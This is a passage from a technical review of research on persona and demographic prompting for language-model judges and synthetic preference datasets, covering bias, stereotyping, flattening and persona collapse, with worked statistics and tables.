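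A persona for a health question should describe what the person knows about the subject of the question, because the role alone is a poor guide to that knowledge. A rater playing one of these roles could easily take "patient" to mean "novice". One post in the community came from someone who had been sober for a year after injecting drugs for 13 years. That person may know more about cravings than many practitioners but little about how a medication works.

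## Rating as a member of a demographic group

Demographic prompting means telling a model judge to answer as a person of a given gender, age, race, level of education or other demographic trait. Researchers can test these personas more directly than most others, because several public datasets record the demographics of the people who rated each text.

The early results were mixed. In 2023, some researchers reported that GPT-3 could simulate parts of a population well enough to test surveys on, while others found that models misrepresented a group's opinions even when told to answer as its members. *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 models on seven datasets covering subjects such as toxicity and hate speech. In extreme cases, adding demographic profiles changed more than 80% of a model's labels, and accuracy rose by up to eight percentage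 points. But none of the changes was consistent across all the models, and the results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Giving the largest model the profile of the person whose rating it was predicting raised its accuracy by only one point on toxicity and three on sentiment.

### Scoring a judge against a group

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini tested whether giving a model a demographic profile brings its ratings closer to those of the group described. They had 23 open-weight models (which anyone can download) rate how intimate tweets are, how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite workplace emails are. Earlier, 971 people had rated the same 7,210 texts on five-point scales, with about six ratings per text. The researchers left out groups with too few annotators, including non-binary and Hispanic people.

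Each model rated every text once without a profile and again with profiles of one or two attributes, such as "You are 35 to 39 years old." The researchers compared the probability that the model gave to each of the five answers with the share of the group's members who had chosen that answer.

They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, or EMD, another name for the Wasserstein-1 distance in *HACHIMI-II*. Here, moving half of the probability by one point on the scale counts as 0.5. For a scale with K points, the score is

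s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1)

A score of 1 means a perfect match. A score of 0 means the judge put all its probability at one end of the scale and the whole group chose the other. The effect of a profile, Δs, is the score with the profile minus the score without it, both measured against the same group.

One of the paper's examples is a sweary Reddit comment hoping that courts will strike down certain laws and that old men will stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and Llama 3.1 70B gave these probabilities:

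| | Not at all offensive | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, man profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama, woman profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The EMD is the sum of the gaps between two rows' running totals, added from the left. For men the totals are 0, 50, 100 and 100, and for the man profile they are 12, 58, 86 and 99. The gaps of 12, 8, 14 and 1 add up to 35 percentage points, so the EMD is 0.35 and the score is 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.91. For women and the woman profile, the EMD is 1.30 and the score is 0.67.

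The two groups have the same average rating, 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, so comparing averages would not show that the men chose the middle of the scale while the women were split.

Although the woman profile's score looks poor, both profiles improved on Llama's scores without a profile, which by the same calculation were only 0.64 against the women's ratings and 0.76 against the men's. The man profile helped much more. Scores for a single text are very noisy, so only averages over many texts are informative. If the one woman who found the comment very offensive had found it not at all offensive, the woman profile would have scored 0.92.

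### Whose ratings a judge matches without a profile

On average across the three tasks, the models' ratings without a profile were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. They matched men's and women's ratings about equally well.

The study compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. White annotators' scores were higher than Black annotators' by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. The 0.047 gap is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point on the scale.

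These gaps are partly due to the number of annotators. Several people's ratings usually spread over the scale, so most predictions are fairly close to them. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator, and a prediction can easily miss a single rating. When the researchers kept one random annotator per group for each text, most of the base models' gaps largely disappeared. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but all 12 of these models remained closer to White annotators.

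The result for education is limited in scope. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to annotators with no more than a high school education.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the five-point offensiveness scale, the models' ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', and again there was no reliable difference by gender. The distance also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age, so it would be about 0.4 points greater for a 65-year-old than for a 25-year-old, twice the difference by race. But demographics explained little of the variation in how far the models' ratings were from individual annotators'. Both studies took their politeness and offensiveness ratings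 from the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found different groups when it compared content-moderation models with annotators from several parts of the world. The models trained on three of the datasets were closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

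### What the profile changed

Adding a profile helped 10 of the 11 base models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect on instruction-tuned models was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles brought these models slightly closer to men and to White annotators, and moved them away from women and from Black and Asian annotators.

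The losses were largest on offensiveness. Telling an instruction-tuned judge that it was Black lowered its score against Black annotators' ratings by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one point in the wrong direction. The scores for women and for Asian annotators fell by 0.035, and the score for Black women fell by 0.087. On politeness, scores did not fall for any minority group.

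To find out why, the researchers compared how much each group's average rating really differed from everyone's with how far the profile moved the judge. These are the results for offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group | Real difference | Shift in instruction-tuned models | Shift in base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |
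| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, but the Black profile raised instruction-tuned judges' ratings by about 50% more than the real difference. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, so the woman profile should have barely changed the judges' ratings, but it raised them by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles move judges towards a stereotype of the group.

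Overshooting describes the shifts reasonably well, but it can't explain the losses by itself. A judge that started at the average of all annotators, 0.052 below Black annotators' average, and moved up by 0.080 would end up only 0.028 above it, so the profile would have helped. The instruction-tuned judges must mostly have started too high, so that any increase took them further from people's ratings. Across judges and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness rating, the more the score fell, with a correlation of −0.93.

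The judges initially rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so profiles that raised their ratings usually helped. Yet only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. For example, Asian annotators rated emails as less polite than average, but the Asian profile raised the judges' ratings. A profile can therefore improve a judge's accuracy by correcting a general error, without reflecting how the group rates politeness.

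Subtracting the White profile's shift from the Black profile's removes any push that the two have in common. The result should match the real gap between Black and White annotators' ratings:

| Task | Real gap | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |

The judges look slightly better in this comparison than in the paper's conclusion. Instruction-tuned models reproduced the gap on intimacy almost exactly, exaggerated the one on offensiveness, and reversed the one on politeness. They seem to capture some of the differences between groups, but a developer couldn't tell in advance which tasks they would get right.

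Instruction tuning is the likely source of the uneven effects, because profiles helped every group when the study tested base versions of the same models. Switching to a base model would still be a poor remedy, because profiles improved base models' scores by only 0.014 on average and these models started 0.077 behind the instruction-tuned ones. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but the effect of a profile was unrelated to model size. Rewording the prompt as an interview in which the annotator had already stated their demographics made the average effect on instruction-tuned models negative for all 16 groups.

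### Adding more attributes

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of the recorded demographic attributes on five tasks, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Profiles with one to three attributes usually gave the best results, and the full profile did worse. On toxicity, Mistral 7B's weighted kappa with human annotators rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 with sexual orientation and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best without any profile, and adding race reduced Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

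The gains are probably somewhat inflated. Eight attributes can form 255 combinations, and luck alone will often make the best of them beat the judge without a profile. There is only one full profile, so it gets no such advantage. Still, on toxicity the full profile was significantly worse for most models, which luck is unlikely to explain.

It's also hard to predict which attributes will help. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ranked attributes by how strongly they influenced people's ratings. For every model and task, this ranking had no significant correlation with how well the model did with each attribute.

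When a profile changes a judge's ratings, the demographics in it may not be the cause. Schäfer and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Claude irrelevant details, such as a star sign, a favourite colour and a house number. These changed the ratings substantially, in some cases more than demographics did, though no particular star sign or colour had a notable effect. Anyone who reports that a persona changed a judge's ratings should therefore also report how a persona made of irrelevant details changes them.

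### From offensive comments to assistant answers

The tweets, comments and emails in these studies are messages that people wrote to other people. Two answers from an assistant are usually both polite, so a judge's exaggerated idea of what offends women would seldom change which one the judge prefers. That idea could matter when developers collect ratings of whether an answer is harmful or insulting, or when a user asks for help with an angry email.

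*LLM-as-a-Demographic* takes its distributions from the probabilities a model gives to answer letters, which can be a poor guide to what the model knows about a group. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models the chance that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models gave to "H" and "T" were far from the odds stated in the prompt.

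They then had models reproduce how groups such as Democrats, women or people from a particular country had answered survey questions. They measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the group's. GPT-4's error was 0.55 when they used its answer probabilities and 0.23 when they asked it to state percentages. Spreading the answers evenly over all the options would have given an error of 0.36, so GPT-4 did better than an even spread only when it stated percentages.

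Occhipinti and colleagues partly addressed this by also checking how often the model's most likely answer matched the group's most common answer. On this check, which doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, the effects of profiles kept the same direction for 14 of the 16 groups. Their results are therefore good evidence of what happens when a judge answers as a member of a group, but weaker evidence of what the judge could report about the group if asked directly.

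### Stereotyping and flattening

Critics of demographic prompting mainly object that it stereotypes and flattens people. It stereotypes when it shifts a rating based on what people expect a group to think, going beyond or against what the group's members say. It flattens when it makes the members of a group, or a whole population of personas, more alike than real people are.

A persona can affect a rating without stereotyping the group, since groups do differ on some questions. *CoMPosT* (2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that exaggerates the features that set a persona apart. Applied to ratings, this definition makes the Black profile's effect on offensiveness a caricature, because it exaggerates a real difference. The woman profile added a difference where there was practically none, and the Asian profile reversed a real one on politeness. Weakening the persona's effect might help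 with the first error but wouldn't correct the other two.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) that both problems come from how developers train language models. People rarely state their race or gender when they write online, and those who mention a group are often outsiders to it. A model told to speak as a member may therefore repeat outsiders' views of the group. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours a group's typical views over its less common ones.

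Researchers recruited 3,200 Americans and compared four language models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 16 demographic groups. For each group, some participants answered questions as themselves, and others who didn't belong to the group imitated its members. When the models were asked to describe life as a White person, a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision, their answers were mostly closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

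This effect did not appear on annotation tasks such as judging whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to people's answers or the models'. Wang and colleagues accept that demographic personas may be permissible for some annotation work. Their evidence of outsider imitation therefore applies more to personas that write or talk than to personas that only choose between two answers.

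They did find flattening on all their questions. In 100 answers from the same persona, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions, and people's answers varied more on nearly every measure. For instance, the models' non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while real participants mentioned that not all non-binary people use "they".

Different personas can also agree with each other too much. In *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 13B play the annotators of two datasets, based on published descriptions of those annotators. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. On tweets about Brexit, the human annotators, three of them Muslims and immigrants and three of them researchers with a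 Western background, had an alpha of 0.35. The personas' alpha was between 0.58 and 0.81, depending on how random the model's output was. On abusive messages to chatbots, the human alpha was 0.65 and the personas' was between 0.60 and 0.91. The paper describes the personas' agreement as higher than the humans' at every setting, but 0.60 is lower than 0.65.

Newer models can show the same lack of variety. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-OSS-120B label hate speech while taking on personas that differed in one attribute, such as race, religion or political views. Alpha between these personas was at least 0.81 for every attribute. The dataset had no matching human groups, so it isn't clear how much the personas should have disagreed. But on two other tasks, where the annotators' demographics were known, matching the persona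 to an annotator's age and ethnicity had very little effect on accuracy. Where it did, it often reduced accuracy, particularly for older African Americans.

Simple remedies help only partly. Wang and colleagues found that names such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of real Black participants than the label "Black man" did, but names helped less for White personas. Making GPT-4's output more random increased its variety, but the text became incoherent before it was as varied as people's answers. Randomness also doesn't reproduce why members of a group disagree. A developer who only wants a wide range of reactions doesn't need demographics, because random personas with details such as a pet's name and a favourite meal produced at least as much variety as demographic personas did.

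Wang and colleagues also object to replacing people with personas even when the personas are accurate. Others have long spoken for disabled people, for example, and have used sighted people in blindfolds to stand in for blind people. Even if a persona predicted blind users' ratings well, using it in their place would exclude them from decisions about a product they use.

One reply to these criticisms is that leaving out the persona doesn't make a judge neutral. Without one, the judge's ratings are already closer to some groups' ratings than to others', and a developer who uses it for everyone may not notice. This is a good reason to check any judge against several groups, but it justifies adding a persona only if that brings the judge's ratings closer to the group's. On offensiveness, adding a persona often moved them further away.

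### Playing a member or estimating the group

Suppose 60 out of 100 people in a group would prefer answer A to answer B. A developer could have a judge play 100 members of the group and choose each time, or ask it once what percentage of the group would choose A.

A judge that thinks A is the more likely choice may pick it all 100 times. A reward model trained on the real choices would learn a small gap between the two scores, but one trained on the role-played choices would keep widening the gap as long as training continued. If the judge instead estimated that 60% prefer A, the developer could use that percentage as the label and preserve the disagreement.

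With only two options, this percentage describes the whole distribution, unlike an average on a five-point scale, as the Reddit comment showed. But even a perfect estimate wouldn't identify the 40 people who prefer B.

Models seem better at describing a group than at answering as its members. Meister and colleagues also had models write 30 answers as if they had sampled them from the group. All five models made errors 9% to 44% larger this way than when they stated percentages.

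In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that models can even be better than people at estimating a group's views. They used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by about 55 women, 55 men and 15 non-binary people. Other people and language models then estimated what percentage of each group would call a comment toxic. With one estimate per comment, GPT models had smaller errors than people did, including members of the group.

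Their explanation is statistical. If k raters each make an estimate and the developer averages them, the expected squared error is

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Bias is the error that raters share on average, V is how much their estimates vary around that shared error, and γ is the correlation between their remaining errors. Adding raters reduces only the last term. With one human rater, all of V adds to the error. A model gives almost the same estimate each time, so its V is small and its error is mostly bias. In this study, the models usually had less bias than people as well.

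The same reasoning applies to first-person ratings. A woman who rates a comment knows her own view, but it may differ from the average view among women. Amin and colleagues found that one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

This is a modest result. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, a single yes-or-no rating has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the average of four ratings has an expected squared error of 0.06. A model with the same expected error is typically wrong by about √0.06, or 24 percentage points. It would be useful to a developer who can't afford five ratings per comment, but it would be a poor substitute for fifty ratings.

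According to Amin and colleagues, models are most likely to do better than human raters when the group is large and varied, when there is money for only a few ratings, or when the available raters don't belong to the group. Human raters are likely to do better when they belong to the group and it is small and close-knit, or when models were trained on little reliable text about it.

Amin and colleagues tested some of these limits on conversations in which more than 100 people had rated the safety of a chatbot's last reply. This is closer to rating an assistant's answers, although rating safety isn't the same as rating preference, and the dataset has no human estimates for comparison. All 16 models' errors increased as the group narrowed from college graduates to female graduates and then to Black or Latina female graduates. But a narrower group isn't always harder to predict. Narrowing Generation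 Z to its men, and then to men with no more than a high school education, reduced several models' errors.

A model could also do well on the toxicity comments just by knowing how toxic most people find them. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimated differences between two groups' ratings of each comment tracked the real differences. For women and men, the correlation was 0.34 for the best model and 0.27 for people estimating their own group's views, a gap that could be due to chance. For men and non-binary people, it was 0.31 for the human estimators but below 0.08 for several models, including GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting. So the models' low overall errors owe much to general knowledge of what people find toxic, and an unconditioned judge might have much of that knowledge too.

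More reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. For a comment that called men trash, Qwen3 32B had to estimate what percentage of non-binary people would find it toxic. It reasoned that non-binary people weren't the target and answered 42%, but the real figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues found that models often started judging whether a comment met a definition of toxicity and stopped considering how people would react. This is the same confusion as between the benefit and prediction instructions, where the judge gives its own verdict when the developer wants a prediction.

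Training a model to be an assistant had mixed effects here as well. For a single estimate, instruction-tuned models had smaller errors than their base versions because their estimates varied much less. But their bias was generally larger. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, it rose from about one percentage point to ten. Asking the same model again doesn't remove bias, so developers need to check even a very consistent judge against ratings from real members of the group.

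## Preference data made by invented populations of users

Researchers can invent the users as well as the ratings. They create thousands of synthetic personas, have a language model predict what each would prefer, and publish the results as a dataset for training or testing assistants. Invented users cost little and can "rate" any new assistant's answers on the day it comes out, but their preferences may not resemble those of a real population.

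### From census records to preference pairs

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, built a dataset of this kind for research on assistants that adapt to people with different values. They worked as follows:

1. They sampled records from a US Census Bureau survey that publishes individual people's answers, which show how age, occupation and income go together.
2. They added scores for five broad personality traits, drawn from published statistics, and quirks and mannerisms from a list of their own. GPT-4 weeded out inconsistent profiles (about 8.5%) and filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle. This produced 1,586 personas, with up to 33 attributes each.
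3. They took 8,011 prompts from PRISM, the collection of real users' conversations and ratings. They kept the 3,868 that were proper questions and that GPT-4 considered controversial.
4. They assigned 200 prompts at random to each persona, which makes 1,586 × 200 = 317,200 preference pairs.
5. GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing the persona. It then read the persona, criticised its answer from that person's point of view and rewrote it. The rewritten answer became the preferred one.

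In the last step, Castricato and colleagues assumed that each persona would prefer the answer rewritten for it, without having anyone choose between the two answers. When they had a model play the persona and choose, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time. But GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, so this mostly confirms that GPT-4 can recognise which answer it tailored to a persona.

The rewriting instructions also gave every persona the same preference for short answers. They included the statement "The demographic prefers short answers" and required GPT-4 to make the new version shorter than the original. If GPT-4 complied, an assistant trained on these pairs could learn that shorter is better and ignore the personas. A judge could also score high without reading the personas, so the 96% would be more informative alongside the score of a judge that wasn't shown them.

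Castricato and colleagues made the assignment in step 4 random so that models wouldn't learn which groups tend to ask about which topics and then rely on that. The drawback is that many personas contain little that is relevant to their questions. One of the paper's two example personas is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who votes Democrat and likes gardening. The other is a ten-year-old girl who hums while concentrating. Her entry for political views is "Too young to have political views", but the procedure would still give her 200 preferences on questions that GPT-4 had selected for being controversial.

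The researchers' tests of assistants also suggest that much of each persona was irrelevant. The assistants adapted their answers best when they first summarised the parts of the persona that mattered for the question. These summaries most often left out age and lifestyle.

### What the human check can show

Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 online workers to check whether people would make the same choices as the models. They assigned four workers to each of 20 personas, and each worker answered ten questions as that persona. The researchers told workers to get into the mindset of someone who "may or may not actually exist" and select the answer that this person would prefer. They then compared the majority choice of three workers with the choice of a language model playing the same persona.

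Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and the workers was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Assuming they would agree on half the questions by chance, they made the same choice on eight or nine questions out of ten. With so few questions per persona, a single different answer changes kappa by 0.2.

This is reasonable evidence that the labels aren't arbitrary, since people who read the description and the two answers usually see the same fit as GPT-4. It isn't evidence that a real person with those attributes would choose that answer, because the workers were proxies too. Proxies can agree with one another and still be wrong, as happened when people predicted what would offend Democrats.

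The task was also easier than rating ordinary answers, because GPT-4 had rewritten one of the two answers to suit the persona. In Dong and colleagues' test on PRISM, where nobody had tailored the answers, GPT-4 matched real users' preferences only 73% of the time.

Castricato and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the labels don't perfectly mimic real preferences. But their conclusion describes the experiment as "a real user study", which is a slight overstatement because the workers, though real people, weren't the users.

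### Collections with millions or billions of personas

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built a far larger collection, PersonaHub, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, and describe it in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They showed a language model text from the web and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike it. The model suggested a paediatric nurse, for instance, for a guideline on giving injections to children.

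Some kinds of people leave few traces on the web, so the model also named people close to each persona, such as a chronically ill child in a nurse's care. The team repeated this step six times and then removed near-duplicates, which left 1,015,863,523 personas, most of them one or two sentences long.

Ge and colleagues point out that this is about 13% of the world's population, but PersonaHub reflects what people publish on the web and isn't a sample of that population. Removing near-duplicates also discards most of the remaining information about how common each type of person is. When Agarwal and colleagues searched PersonaHub for "india", they found only about 1,300 personas, presumably because they used only the part Tencent had released.

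Ge and colleagues wanted to make training material more varied, and none of this is a serious problem for that purpose. A model asked to write a maths problem for a chemical kinetics researcher writes about reaction rates, and for a removal driver it writes about fuel. The problems become serious when someone treats the same personas as a population of raters.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Personas* follow population statistics much more closely. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, explain the four stages:

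| Stage | What it adds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five personality traits, each with a short description | Random draws from a standard distribution |
| 2 | Age, education, occupation, marital status, location | A statistical model of census tables and other records |
| 3 | Cultural background, skills, career goals, hobbies | A language model that has read the first two stages |
| 4 | Nine descriptions covering work, money, health, food and so on | A language model that has read the earlier stages |

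The second stage prevents impossible combinations, such as a three-year-old surgeon. The collection now covers seven countries and contains about 53 million personas, but it has fewer invented people because each record includes several personas for the same person. The first release had 600,000 personas in 100,000 records. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) has 6 million personas, and Nvidia lists it as having 1 million records.

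Nvidia uses these personas in several stages of training its Nemotron models. For example, in simulated conversations, one model plays a user with a persona from the collection while another learns to use software tools on that user's behalf.

Meyer and Corneil call the personas "grounded" in the sense that their proportions of ages, jobs and places match the real population. No persona comes from the records of one real person. A language model used each persona's demographics and personality to guess the details that would help most with rating an answer, such as skills or attitude to money.

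It's hard to avoid guessing what an invented user wants because public datasets are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people, as *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) explains. A census may record a nurse's income and a separate survey may record other nurses' values, but neither records what this nurse wants from an assistant. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses Nemotron personas to vary simulated users' routines and language, and rightly doesn't treat the listed attributes as true preferences.

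The largest collection so far, *MatrAIx* (2026), has 8.3 billion records, roughly one for every person alive, in a format with 1,290 attributes. Most large collections contain only invented people, but this one also includes records that draw on real biographies, reviews and surveys. In a test with 400 trials, models playing the personas correctly showed or withheld the assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. Like PERSONA's human check, this test measures whether the models follow the persona description.

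### Inferring a persona from a preference

Researchers can also start with a preference and infer what kind of person would hold it. In ordinary preference data, the rejected answer counts as worse, even though some users would have wanted it. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who wants to take brownies to a cake sale. Most people chose a simple answer, but a practical person might have preferred the rejected one, which also covered packaging.

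The team gave language models a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. For each answer, the models described in one sentence a user who would prefer it. They had to describe broad traits and interests rather than race or other protected characteristics.

GPT-4o checked each persona by reading it and choosing between the two answers. When Llama 3.1 405B wrote the personas, GPT-4o picked the intended answer 91% of the time. Accuracy was only about six points lower for personas written for rejected answers than for those written for chosen ones. Three PhD students rated 80 personas and found both kinds plausible, though they thought the ones for rejected answers would fit fewer people.

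The 91% is less impressive than it sounds, because the personas state the preference. One describes a user who "prefers comprehensive, detailed information", so any competent judge would pick the longer answer. The score doesn't show that the annotator who chose that answer fit the description. Balepur and colleagues recognise that many personas can explain the same choice. Someone who prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak" as a dinner suggestion may be a vegetarian, or may just like enthusiasm.

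The personas are more useful as a summary of what annotators tend to choose. In BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers, words such as "meticulous" were typical of personas for chosen answers, while "concise" and "to-the-point" were typical of those for rejected ones. So these annotators tended to prefer detailed answers, whereas PERSONA told GPT-4 that everybody prefers short ones.

### What training on inferred personas changed

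Balepur and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the chosen answer when given the prompt and the matching persona. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same pairs without personas. Both models received personas during testing, and a model judge compared their answers:

| | Model trained with personas wins | Tie | Model trained without them wins |
|---|---|---|---|
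| Better tailored to the persona | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Better answer to the question | 39% | 29% | 32% |

The advantage was larger for personas inferred from rejected answers. This makes sense, because ordinary training favours majority tastes and leaves the model less able to serve users with other tastes. The exact percentages are uncertain, since the judge agreed with two of the researchers on only 62% of verdicts about tailoring.

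Eight students also tested the models by writing 144 personas for questions that students might ask and rating the answers. Training with personas clearly improved how well the answers to questions from BeaverTails were tailored, without making them less relevant. The improvement was small on questions from the other dataset.

These ratings are closer to first-person ratings than anything in PERSONA, because the students who wrote down the needs also judged the answers. But each student wrote three personas per question and presumably imagined some of them, since one person is unlikely to have three different sets of needs.

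The trained model also followed personas too readily, even when they were irrelevant to the question or called for biased or inaccurate answers. Training on inferred personas evidently teaches a model to follow a description of a user. This is useful if users describe themselves accurately, but it gives developers no new information about what different people want.

### Survey answers compared with PersonaHub

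Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, started from real people's answers to a values survey of nationally representative samples in 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept the 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave. They gave a language model a respondent's demographics and answers to one group of questions, and it wrote five scenarios, each with one reply that fits the person's answers and one that conflicts with them. Another prompt expanded the replies to the length of normal assistant answers.

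In one scenario, factory workers are considering an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises the user not to join. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's survey answers.

These are grounded personas, since each comes from a real respondent's records, but the preferences are still synthetic because the respondents never saw the replies. A person who disapproves of unofficial strikes, for example, might still want an assistant to set out both options.

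To test whether the survey answers were worth using, Agarwal and colleagues put PersonaHub's India-related personas through the same process and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. The models then responded to 900 dilemmas, such as whether to share bonuses equally or by merit, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses on nine cultural dimensions, using seven-point scales. The error in the table is the average distance between these scores and India's real scores, which come from a separate survey of middle managers.

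| Training data | Preference pairs | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub | 5,000 | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, random sample | 5,000 | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all Indian data | 18,096 | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The fair comparison is between the two sets of 5,000 pairs, where the survey-based data reduced the error two and a half times as much as PersonaHub's data. Comparing PLURAL's headline figure of 27.7% with PersonaHub's 7.0% would exaggerate the benefit of the survey, because PLURAL's figure comes from more than three times as much data.

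That gap may partly reflect which personas the search found, because a persona that contains the word "india" may describe an importer in London or a historian of the Mughal Empire. The test also covers only one country's average scores, so a dataset in which every Indian held the average opinion could do just as well.

People in India also compared answers from the PLURAL-trained model and the original one. They had an estimated 72% chance of picking the PLURAL-trained model's answer as more typical of Indian values. The researchers also asked them which answer better matched their own values, but analysed only the question about the country. They argue that their samples were too small to estimate a population's values from personal answers. That is a fair reason not to generalise, but analysing the personal answers would have provided first-person ratings, which are rare in this research.

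PLURAL's preference pairs preserved much of the variety in the survey. A simple statistical model could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using the pairs alone, compared with 89% using the survey answers and 20% by guessing. Training then removed most of this variety. Models trained separately for each of the five countries differed from one another only about 18% as much as the countries do. A different training method raised this to 30%.

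### How accurate personas can be too alike

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* directly tests whether a population of personas is as varied as the people it stands for. The researchers used Amazon reviews by about 268,000 people to learn a map of preferences that places people with similar tastes close together. They had two language models play personas and react to selected products, then placed the personas on the same map. Some personas were based on a real reviewer's history, while others were freely invented.

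Grounding helped a great deal. On one measure of the distance between the two populations, it brought the personas about 30 times closer to real users. But the grounded personas still had far too little variety:

| Measure | Grounded personas | Matched real users |
|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 0.72 to 0.85 | – |
| Coverage | 4.6% to 9.4% | – |
| Similarity within a group | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.56 to 0.68 |

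Rank accuracy measures how well the personas reproduce the order in which real users would rank individual products. If the score is the share of pairs put in the right order, 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

Coverage measures how much of the whole population of real users the personas represent. Each real user on the map is given a circle just large enough to include a fixed number of their nearest real neighbours, and coverage is the share of circles that contain at least one persona. If each circle includes five neighbours, a second sample of real users as large as the first would cover about 97% of the circles. A circle would stay empty only if the five people nearest its centre all came from the first sample, which has a probability of about (1/2)⁵ = 3%. A much smaller sample would cover fewer circles, so coverage also depends on how many personas the researchers generate.

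Similarity within a group is the average cosine similarity between members' positions, where 1 means two members' preferences point in exactly the same direction. Real users in the same group had clearly different preferences, while personas in the same group had nearly identical ones.

Good rank accuracy can hide this. Suppose that in each of ten pairs of products, 80% of users prefer the more popular one, independently of their other choices. A thousand personas that always pick the more popular product will match a real user's choice 80% of the time, which is within the range in the table. Yet all thousand personas make the same ten choices, which only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of real users would make.

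In this example, the personas are wrong only about people with less common tastes. Those mistakes are tolerable for a developer who only wants to know which product is more popular, but they affect the labels that matter most for adapting answers to different users. The example uses product reviews rather than ratings of an assistant's answers, but the same problem could arise with any pairs where most people share a preference.

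*What Would GPT Click* (2026) had a model play many different personas and choose where each would click first in a user interface. The personas nearly always agreed, choosing an average of only 1.16 different options per task. A single prompt covering the whole population matched real users' clicks more closely. Similarly, models reproduce a group's survey answers better when they state percentages than when they play its members.

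### Persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this loss of variety persona collapse. They gave eight models the same 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes, and had them complete a personality questionnaire with 44 questions. They compared the results with those of 2,058 Americans. Besides coverage, they measured complexity, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which similar respondents differ. Four of the models show how differently collapse can look:

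| | Coverage | Complexity | Gap between high and low personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | – | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 5.1 | 13.7 |
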